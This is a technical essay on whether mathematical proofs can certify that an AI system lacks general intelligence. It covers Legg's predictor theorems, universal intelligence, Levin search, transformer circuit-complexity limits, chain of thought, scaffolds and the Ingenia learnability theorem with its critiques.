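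The time limit is very generous. A laptop that performs ten billion steps a second and spends an hour on each bit stays within the limit from the 51st bit on. Legg notes that the proof also works with a limit that grows faster, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. He calls the sequences that do require long predictors "practically impossible to compute". The contractor's 10-kilobyte program could therefore be outside *P*₁₀₀,₀₀₀ and still learn every pattern that a real machine could produce at a tolerable speed.

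Legg concludes instead that very powerful predictors must be complex and that no elegant computable theory of prediction can be universal. This is right if "powerful" means belonging to *P*ₙ for a large *n*, but a board worried about what a model might do in the world has no reason to use the word that way.

But the short predictor is far too slow to use. After 100 bits, it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs, the longest of them 100 bits (about a dozen characters), for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps.

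A predictor with limited running time fails on some sequences that people could generate in practice. Legg notes that the flipping argument still works when running time counts, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. A predictor that takes a second per guess fails on a sequence that takes little more than a second per bit to generate. The freight company could generate such a sequence for its own customs model in an afternoon. But it could do the same for a superhuman predictor, so this kind of failure does not distinguish narrow systems from general ones.

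### Proofs of power and proofs of weakness

Another of Legg's theorems limits what a formal system can prove about predictors. If the system can express claims of the form "*p* belongs to *P*ₙ" and proves only truths, then beyond some value of *n* it cannot prove such a claim about any predictor, even though infinitely many predictors belong to *P*ₙ.

The argument uses a program that lists all the system's proofs, looks for one that ends with "*p* belongs to *P*ₙ" for some *p*, and prints the first such *p* it finds. The program consists of a fixed text plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits. Anything it prints therefore has a complexity of at most a constant plus about log₂ *n*. But every member of *P*ₙ has a complexity of at least about *n*, which exceeds that limit when *n* is large, so the search never finds a proof. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems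 and languages this happens once *n* is on the order of 1,000.

Legg concludes that there is a limit to how far mathematics can analyse intelligent systems in general. The theorem blocks proofs that a predictor is powerful, so a vendor could not prove that a predictor was nearly universal. It does not block proofs of weakness, which are what a guarantee of non-generality needs. The proof that the contractor's program does not belong to *P*₁₀₀,₀₀₀, for example, works at a value of *n* a hundred times higher than Legg's estimate.

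The theorem still gives the board a weaker reason to worry, because if nobody can prove that a system is powerful, the lack of such a proof is not evidence that it is weak.

### A score for every possible agent

Membership of *P*ₙ is all or nothing, because a single missed sequence disqualifies a predictor. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a measure that gives credit for partial success. They describe intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formally as

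$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Each extra bit in the shortest description of an environment halves its weight. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which gets a very low score because it does very well in one environment but badly in nearly all the others. A simple learner that kept a table of which actions had led to reward would score higher.

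The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the range of environments but rejects this weighting. The choice of language also matters more than is apparent from the formula. For example, a language could use the one-bit program "1" to mean "chess against an opponent whom Deep Blue always beats", with a reward of 1 for winning, and start every other program with 0. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue would score at least 0.5. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to make little difference among reasonable languages, but the formula does not define "reasonable".

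No algorithm can compute the score. Finding an environment's complexity requires ruling out all the shorter programs, but some of these will still be running without a result, and deciding whether they will ever finish is the halting problem. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and the rewards in each can continue forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

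An analyst can still prove an upper limit on an agent's score. The weights add up to at most 1, and the length of any program that describes an environment gives a minimum for that environment's weight. So if the analyst proves that an agent earns nothing in an environment with a 20-bit description, the agent's score is at most 1 − 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth below 1. Proving a usefully low limit would take similar proofs for a large share of the simplest environments.

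There is also no obvious cut-off for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score, and they wonder whether people would do much better than some existing learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

The formula also ignores how long the agent takes to act. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition fits on one line, but no computer can run AIXI.

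### Short programs that search through all the others

The same idea has computable versions that are also short. Leonid Levin published the best known, Levin search, in 1973. It applies to problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel, giving a program of *l* bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, and stops when one of them outputs a correct solution. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. If some *l*-bit program solves the problem in *T* steps, including the check, Levin search solves it in at most 2ˡ × *T* steps.

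Those few lines can therefore solve every checkable problem that any program can solve, given enough time. If a 40-bit program can solve a problem in one second, they could take about 35,000 years to solve it. If the program is 1,000 bits long instead, they could take 10³⁰¹ seconds.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces the multiplying factor to 5. Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time, then runs the fastest program it has found. It works for any problem with an exact specification, even if answers are slow to check. However, it adds a fixed delay that doubles with every extra bit in the proof's length, and Hutter calls the resulting constants "tremendous".

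AIXItl extends this approach to agents that act in a changing environment. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the user sets a maximum program length *l*, a maximum number of steps *t* for each decision, and a proof length *l_P*. Before it begins, AIXItl searches every string of *l_P* bits for proofs that a program never overestimates its own future reward, and it keeps the programs for which it finds one. For each decision, it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest reward estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has such a proof.

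The text of AIXItl grows only with the logarithm of the three limits. Raising *l* from 80,000 bits to 80 billion adds about 20 bits. Each decision takes on the order of 2ˡ × *t* steps, or about 10²⁴,⁰⁹¹ when *l* is 80,000 and *t* is a billion. Preparation takes a further *l_P*² × 2^*l_P* steps. Hutter accepts that a direct implementation is possible for toy problems at best.

Whether AIXItl would be generally intelligent depends on which other programs exist within the limits. If one of them outperforms people and can justify its estimates, AIXItl should outperform people too. But Hutter acknowledges that some programs may make good decisions that they cannot justify, or can justify only with a proof longer than *l_P*.

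A simpler construction avoids this condition, at least if general intelligence is defined as passing a fixed set of machine-graded tasks with a time limit for each. It is a program that goes through all programs in order of length, runs each one on the tasks, and permanently adopts the first that passes. Its text consists of the tasks, their grader and a short loop. If any program is general by this definition, this one is too once it has finished searching. A rule that certified every program below a certain length as not general would therefore be unsound, unless the cut-off were below the length of this program or the rule also limited the search time. If the tasks are to prove theorems or win games, a few kilobytes might be enough for the program, though a grader that needed a stored answer key would make it longer.

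### What a computing budget adds

A solver can avoid the search by learning. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of program length, observed that experience lets a solver describe useful programs more briefly. Achille and Soatto (2025) build on this observation in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. Forty shared bits can therefore make a solver about a trillion times faster. The paper also shows that a solver with no penalty for time can rely on brute force and doesn't need to learn anything.

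AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, shows that a few pages of code, run on a budget that a company can afford, can produce a far more capable system than a reader might guess from the code's length. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, and that AlphaZero used no human data. Yet training produced large networks that played at a superhuman level. Training barely changes the Kolmogorov complexity, because anyone with the short program and its random seed could reproduce the network. AlphaZero was superhuman only at board games, so it is not an example of a short program that became general.

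Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They estimate it from how a network's errors fall during training. Such a measure would suit the board's question better than Kolmogorov complexity, but they caution that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

The text of the freight company's training code does not determine how long the engineers will run it. A claim that the code cannot produce general intelligence therefore means nothing until someone states how many steps it may take. Legal and proposed limits on computing are set in roughly the same terms.

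Brute-force search is not a concern once the computing budget is fixed. With 10²⁶ steps, Levin search is guaranteed to find a solver only if it is at most 86 bits long, or about eleven characters. But a 10-kilobyte program need not use brute force, and neither Legg's theorems nor the running time of Levin search rules out a program of that size that learns to be generally intelligent within the same 10²⁶ steps.

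## Architectures with provable limits

Short training code can still produce a capable model, so the freight company's board needs some other feature of the pipeline that limits every possible result. An obvious candidate is the architecture, which the engineers choose before training starts and which fixes the set of functions the network could compute, whatever its parameters. If every function in that set is too weak to be general, then so is every model the pipeline could produce, and nobody has to examine the data or the training run. This is the most direct way to guarantee non-generality, and it works well for very simple architectures. Transformers, which nearly all large language models use, also have proven limits, but these mostly disappear once the model can write down intermediate steps.

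### Models that are weak by construction

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs "flag" if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a customs form has one box for claiming a duty exemption and another for attaching the certificate, and the form is wrong if exactly one box is ticked. No linear classifier whose only inputs are these two boxes (1 if ticked, 0 if blank) can flag every wrong form and pass every correct one. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The classifier must pass a blank form, so *t* is at least 0. It must flag a form with either single tick, so *a* and *b* both exceed *t*. Then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the classifier wrongly flags a form with both ticks. More training would not help, because the proof covers every choice of weights and threshold.

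The limit depends on the inputs. An engineer could make the problem trivial by adding a third input that is 1 when exactly one box has a tick. If the inputs came from the inner layers of a large language model, the board would have to count that model as part of the system.

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. If each question concerns one box and no path has more than 20 questions, the tree uses at most 20 bits of any form. It therefore passes the 60-bit rule, the simple sound check described earlier, provided that it keeps no memory between forms. Such a tree cannot determine whether an odd number of 21 boxes are ticked, because every path leaves at least one box unread, and changing that box changes the right answer but not the tree's output. This proof depends on the depth limit, since a large enough tree can represent any function of a fixed set of boxes.

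A finite-state controller, such as the logic of a simple lift, reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states according to a table. A controller with 1,000 states cannot reliably tell whether two ten-digit binary numbers, read one after the other, are the same. There are 1,024 possible first numbers, so at least two of them leave the controller in the same state. If the second number is one of those two, the controller gives the same answer whichever of them came first, and in one case that answer is wrong. Every real computer is also a finite-state controller, because its memory is finite, but a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power 128 billion states. A useful guarantee therefore has to depend on the machine having few states.

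These proofs need no unproved assumptions, and each one names a small task that a child with a pencil could do.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

None of these models can extract much information from a paragraph describing the goods, so the freight company would probably use a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. Chips can work on all positions in a layer at once, which makes training fast, but the number of consecutive steps does not grow with the length of the text.

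Circuit complexity, a branch of computer science, can make this limit precise. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input length *n* grows, and a size that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. Such circuits are powerful enough to multiply and divide long numbers.

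*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only TC⁰ problems in one pass. The proof assumes that for an input of *n* tokens, each number inside the network has at most about log *n* bits, which is enough to record a position in the text. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the basic method for proving such results, which is to replace each part of each layer with a small circuit, using threshold gates for the averages, and then connect the circuits. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

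*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more bits of precision than any practical model uses. With fewer bits, the limit is tighter. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it uses a constant number of bits and rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. The circuits in this smaller class have no threshold gates and provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

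### Five crates

For a problem believed to lie outside TC⁰, picture five bays, A to E, holding crates of tea, silk, rice, zinc and wool in that order. A list of instructions tells a worker to swap the crates in two bays at a time:

1. Swap A and B. The order is now silk, tea, rice, zinc, wool.
2. Swap B and D. The order is now silk, zinc, rice, tea, wool.
3. Swap A and D. The order is now tea, zinc, rice, silk, wool.

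The question is whether a list of *n* swaps returns every crate to its original bay. Here the answer is no, because the silk and zinc crates have changed places. Five crates have only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite-state controller with 120 states can answer correctly for a list of any length.

In 1986, David Barrington proved that this puzzle is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Simple constant-depth circuits can translate any NC¹ problem into a list of rearrangements of five objects. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the puzzle, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe they cannot, but no one has proved this assumption, written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, researchers have not even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary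 computer can solve in polynomial time.

The boundary depends little on what people find difficult. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), TC⁰ circuits can compose the elements of any "solvable" group, and the rearrangements of four objects form such a group. A single pass can therefore be enough for the puzzle with four crates, but probably not for the one with five.

The theorem also gives no length at which a particular transformer must fail, and the crate example shows that any such length could be large. A network could process 1,000 swaps in ten rounds, rather than 1,000 consecutive stages, by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the 500 results in pairs, and so on. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that attention can copy information from a chosen position and that the small network in each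 layer can act as a lookup table. Combining two rearrangements takes a table of 120 × 120, or 14,400, entries. If each round took two layers, 36 layers would be enough for 262,144 swaps, about as many tokens as a long context window holds. The architecture permits this method, though training might not find it. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their limits are asymptotic and do not stop a transformer from solving hard problems when the input is small.

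### Writing out the steps

Language models rarely have to answer in one pass. A model adds each token it generates to its input and runs again, so it can write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before giving its answer. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output.

In the crate puzzle, the model can write down the new arrangement after every swap. Each pass then only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement, which a transformer with one or two layers can do. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes training models on the same puzzle with written steps of this kind. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of random rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as picking one of the five at random. With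 written steps, even shallow networks learned the task.

Feng and colleagues prove a similar contrast for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do either task in one pass at every input length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in that length. But if it writes out its working, constant width is enough, with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the depth of the whole computation grows with the length of the working.

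How much a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta bring together the main results:

| Steps written for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | About log *n* bits of precision |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ | The same precision, softmax attention |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite-state controller can, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² time | The same precision, averaging hard attention |
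| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | The same precision, averaging hard attention |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can | Hard attention with arbitrary precision, or softmax attention with about log *n* bits |

Softmax attention, which real models use, blends information from all positions, while hard attention uses only the positions with the highest score. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps. Its proofs of what such models can do also assume a slightly generalised form of the step that rescales numbers inside the network, but its upper limits do not need that assumption.

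Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved the first result in the last row. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine one step at a time, using hard attention to look up what the machine last wrote at the current tape position. Pérez and colleagues point out that the proof fails if precision is fixed, because it needs numbers of unlimited precision to keep track of positions. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, removed the need for hard attention by simulating a machine with counters instead of a tape. To handle arbitrary text, their construction also needs information about the relative positions of tokens.

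These theorems rule out any guarantee based on the transformer architecture alone, because if some program is generally intelligent, then some transformer with unlimited steps computes the same outputs. They are not evidence that a particular model is general, since the same architecture also includes a network that outputs "flag" for every form. They also do not show that training would find the capable network.

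The board could instead limit the number of written steps, which would provably restrict the problems a transformer can solve. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows, without any unproved assumption about complexity, that raising the limit from about *n* steps to about *n*^1.01 lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before, and that the same holds for larger limits. But the result rests on a classical theorem proved by the same kind of answer-flipping as in Legg's proof, so it does not identify a useful task that the cap would prevent.

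### The argument from computation per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, try to derive a limit for language models, and for agents built on them, by counting arithmetic operations. They estimate that a model performs about *N*² × *d* operations on a prompt of *N* tokens, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The count does not depend on the prompt's meaning. On their system, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task whose complexity is *n*³ or higher, where *n* is smaller than *N*, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also infer that one agent cannot, in general, check another's work on such tasks.

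A single pass does perform a fixed number of operations for a prompt of a given length, but the paper's conclusion does not follow. One of its examples is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, which takes about *n*³ operations by the schoolbook method. A prompt containing both matrices has at least 2*n*² tokens, so by the paper's formula a single pass performs at least 4*n*⁴ × *d* operations, more than the multiplication needs. The operation count therefore leaves open whether the model can multiply the matrices.

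Another example is checking whether a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker must compare every route, about 10¹⁷ in all. A standard exact method, dynamic programming, needs only about 20² × 2²⁰ steps (roughly 400 million), less than a two-hundredth of the operations their Llama model performs for 17 tokens. To prove that the model cannot do a task, they would need to show that every method is too slow. The time-hierarchy theorem they cite does not show this for their examples, because it proves only that some problems need more time.

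Sikka and Sikka doubt that writing long chains of thought lets models escape the limit, partly because each step still has the same complexity. But a Turing machine does a tiny, fixed amount of work per step and can compute anything computable, given enough steps. Their claim that real token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks is stronger, but that is a limit on how long the model runs, and its operator can raise the budget.

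### Loops that leave no written steps

Counting written tokens would not be enough to enforce a cap either. A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that such a model can replace much of a written chain of thought with internal computation and still be capable of general-purpose computing. In the paper's construction, one token summarises as many consecutive steps as there are loops. According to the paper, the hidden steps may be hard to learn because ordinary next-token training does not directly teach them.

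*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters whose users can increase the number of loops after training. The TC⁰ limit still applies if the number of loops is fixed. If the number of loops can grow with the input, the number of layers in the network's file no longer limits its depth.

### Adding memory, tools and repeated calls

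A scaffold can do the same for a model whose architecture really is weak. A Turing machine is a finite-state controller attached to an unlimited tape, so adding external memory can turn one of the weakest kinds of machine into a universal one. Even a linear classifier can be a component of a universal machine. With weights of −1 and −1 and a threshold of −1.5, it outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates, so a scaffold that called the classifier repeatedly and stored the results could run any program. Nearly all the intelligence would then be in the scaffold, but the system as a whole could be general even though a proof of the classifier's limits remained true.

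Much simpler scaffolds can also overcome a component's limit. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) considers a component that can combine only a small, fixed number of rearrangements of five objects per call. The scaffold cuts a long list of rearrangements into chunks and passes the current arrangement from one call to the next, which takes only seven bits because there are 120 possible arrangements. With chunks of ten, a list of 1,000 swaps takes 100 calls. If each call independently had a 0.1% chance of error, the final result would be right about 90% of the time.

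A proof about one component therefore covers one call to it. To extend the proof to the system, the analyst needs a limit on the number of calls and on what the scaffold itself computes. If a transformer's one-pass functions are in TC⁰, and a scaffold makes at most 100 calls with only TC⁰ processing between them, the whole system is still in TC⁰, because 100 fixed-depth circuits in a row still have a fixed depth. If the number of calls can grow with the length of the input, this argument fails. The freight company can enforce such a cap in its own software, but an employee who copies answers from one session into the next is acting as a scaffold too. (How much real scaffolds improve real models is a matter for testing.)

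### Problems that people fail too

Suppose the board could enforce all of this and someone proved TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The engineers could then show that their model fails on some sufficiently long list of swaps. That would still be poor evidence that it lacks general intelligence, since people also fail on long enough problems. Sikka and Sikka mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves doubles with each added disc. With 30 discs it takes over a billion moves, or 34 years at one move a second. Merrill and Sabharwal list planning and the satisfiability of logical formulas among the problems beyond a single pass, and no human can reliably solve large instances of either.

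The comparison must also allow people and models the same aids. Few people could say at a glance where five crates would be after 50 swaps, though most could work it out with a pencil. A transformer restricted to one pass is more like a person without a pencil. Definitions of general intelligence based on human performance normally allow people time to think, so failure without written steps is weak evidence about a model that can write them.

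A limit counts against general intelligence if it excludes tasks that the definition requires, at sizes that people can manage. The proofs about small trees and controllers can show this because they give exact sizes. The TC⁰ theorem does not show it, and no proof could show that a deep transformer must fail to track the crates through 50 swaps, because combining the swaps in pairs would take only six rounds. The freight company could therefore have a sound guarantee today if it used a 20-question decision tree on the form's tick boxes and kept the surrounding software equally simple. But it would lose automated checking of the written descriptions of goods, which is probably what it wanted a neural network for.

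## Theorems about what training can produce

A transformer's architecture allows many networks that no training run would find. The freight company could therefore keep the transformer and look for a proof that training on examples cannot produce general intelligence, even if the architecture allows it. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists announced such a proof in 2024, but it does not support their conclusion about AI. Other negative results about learning also don't establish what a particular training run will produce. There is better evidence for the opposite worry, that training on a plain prediction task can produce a network that itself learns.

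### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They give her ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person did in it, without errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, no longer than a set limit *K*, whose success rate *p* on randomly drawn situations satisfies

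$$p - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

The program succeeds in a situation if it outputs something a person might do there. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains the human ones for situation *s*, and *n* is the length of a situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so the program only has to beat chance by the margin ε. That margin may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. If *d* is 2 and *n* is 1,000, beating chance by one in a million is enough. Dr Ingenia may also fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*.

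Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem states that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only polynomially with *n*. The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here a solver receives random strings of *n* bits, each with a one-bit label, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label, or no program of that size is right more often than

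$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* at 1,000 and *c* at one half, the best possible edge over a coin flip is about three in ten billion. The solver has to say which case holds. Van Rooij and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Shuichi Hirahara the result that this is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems, even one that uses random choices, but nobody has proved it.

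Now suppose that a fast learning method M could do Dr Ingenia's task. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the two labels as behaviours, set *K* equal to *k*, and run M on the samples.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

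If a perfect program exists, M will find a program that does noticeably better than a coin flip on at least some attempts. If none exists, no program of the permitted size can pass the test. The procedure is therefore correct with high probability, and since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that machine learning will almost certainly not produce human-like AI within the next few decades, and that systems which seem human-like are "decoys". They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also think that real engineers have a harder job than Dr Ingenia, because real data are messy.

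### Whose behaviour is the learner learning?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses the symbol 𝒟 for two things. 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A learner that can handle human behaviour may not be able to handle whatever strings and labels Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, so step 1 of the procedure may fail even though M does everything Dr Ingenia asks of it.

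Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work with "image recognition" in place of "human-like AI". It would then show that nobody can train a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though engineers have done this since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell brighter-than-average images from darker ones.

The very low bar also exposes this gap in a way Guerzhoy does not mention. Suppose people stay silent in 5% of situations, and a behaviour picked at random would be appropriate less than 1% of the time. A program that always stays silent is then right in at least 5% of situations, well above chance, and Dr Ingenia can find it by counting how often each behaviour occurs. Nobody would call this program human-like, but it meets the formal requirement. If any one response is common enough in human behaviour to beat chance this way, human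 behaviour is an easy case of AI-by-Learning. The hard cases are distributions whose labels look random to anyone who has not found the program that generates them.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has defended the proof on social media by stressing that 𝒟 is not wholly arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate the samples. This restriction excludes too little. A fast program can generate gibberish that no person would ever produce. It can also generate the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to learn the pattern from examples. No point-by-point reply to Guerzhoy seems to have appeared. An article from Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. This comparison is about what models explain and doesn't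 address the dispute over 𝒟.

The proof might be repairable if human behaviour contained an unlearnable part. People can compute a hash function by hand, for example. Guerzhoy answers that they would need pen and paper, and that if the data included the written working, the function might be easy to learn. If the data left out something essential, such as a secret key, the learner would certainly fail to predict the result, but this would be uninteresting because a human observer without the key would fail too. Any algorithm that people carry out probably also exists as published code, which a learner could find in its training data.

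A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because each unit processes a small patch of the image and the network reuses the same units everywhere. Children have biases that suit human behaviour, since they become human-like within a few years from samples of what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution prepared the child's brain for this. The question would then be whether engineers can find a good enough starting point.

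Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues more speculatively that if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable for any physical process, then either the usual assumption that P ≠ NP is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. This dilemma is awkward for anyone who thinks that no physical process could produce such creatures quickly, but it does not bear directly on the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

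If 𝒟 can be any distribution that a fast program can sample, the theorem holds under the usual assumptions and shows that no fast learner succeeds on every such distribution. Learning theorists have known versions of this result since the 1980s. The theorem does not show that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which learners fail, so the proof of the main claim fails. Guerzhoy has not proved the reverse and does not claim to have. Even a repaired proof would give the board less than it wants, because a system could be generally intelligent without behaving like a person.

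### Why other negative results do not reach a particular run

The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists two "no free lunch" theorems, one for learning from labelled examples and one for optimisation. David Wolpert proved in 1996 the version for learning, which states that no learner beats any other on cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible rules. Suppose a customs form has three tick boxes, so there are eight possible forms, and each form has one of two labels. If engineers have the labels for five forms, the other three can be labelled in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, any learner, whether a deep network or a coin toss, gets an average of one and a half of the three forms right.

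The theorem depends on giving every rule equal weight. With 20 boxes there are about a million possible forms and about 2 to the power of a million ways to label them. Programs of up to a kilobyte can express fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ of these labellings. Customs rules come from the tiny minority with short descriptions, because officials had to write them down, so a learner that favours such rules has an advantage. If the theorem's average applied to our world, people could not learn from experience either. The same survey also lists "free lunch" results, in which some methods do beat others overall, for optimisation in continuous spaces and for coevolution.

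Results on the hardness of training have a similar limitation. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of labelled examples perfectly. Engineers can nevertheless train networks with billions of parameters, because they do not need a perfect fit, nobody chose their data to be difficult, and they can make the network bigger. If the inputs are strings of bits and no string appears with two different labels, a network with one hidden unit for each training example can always fit the data, because a single threshold unit can recognise a single string.

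Guerzhoy uses logical formulas to explain why worst-case results do not transfer to particular cases. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula is NP-complete in general, but a simple algorithm solves the problem quickly if each condition in the formula has only two terms. Showing that a particular formula is hard therefore takes a proof about that formula. A board that wanted to rely on training being hard would likewise need a proof about its own data and network. Even then, a training run could succeed by luck, although no method would be guaranteed to succeed.

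Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2019) reached a stranger result in *Learnability Can Be Undecidable*. Here, unlike in Rice's theorem, "undecidable" means that a statement can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. The learner in their example chooses which visitors to a website an advertisement should target. It sees a random sample of visitors and must pick a finite set that covers nearly as much of the future traffic as any finite set could.

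This is easy if each visitor has a whole number. The learner finds the largest number in its sample and picks every number up to that one, which covers most of the traffic once the sample is big enough. But if visitors correspond to points on a line, the method fails because there are infinitely many points below any point. Ben-David and colleagues prove that whether any other method works depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the points on the line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown that the standard axioms do not settle how many there are.

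The result cannot apply to the freight company, because a customs declaration is a file of limited size. There are only finitely many possible declarations, and the learner in the example could pick all of them. The theorem also counts any mathematical function from samples to sets as a learner, whether or not a computer could compute it.

### Training that produces an optimiser

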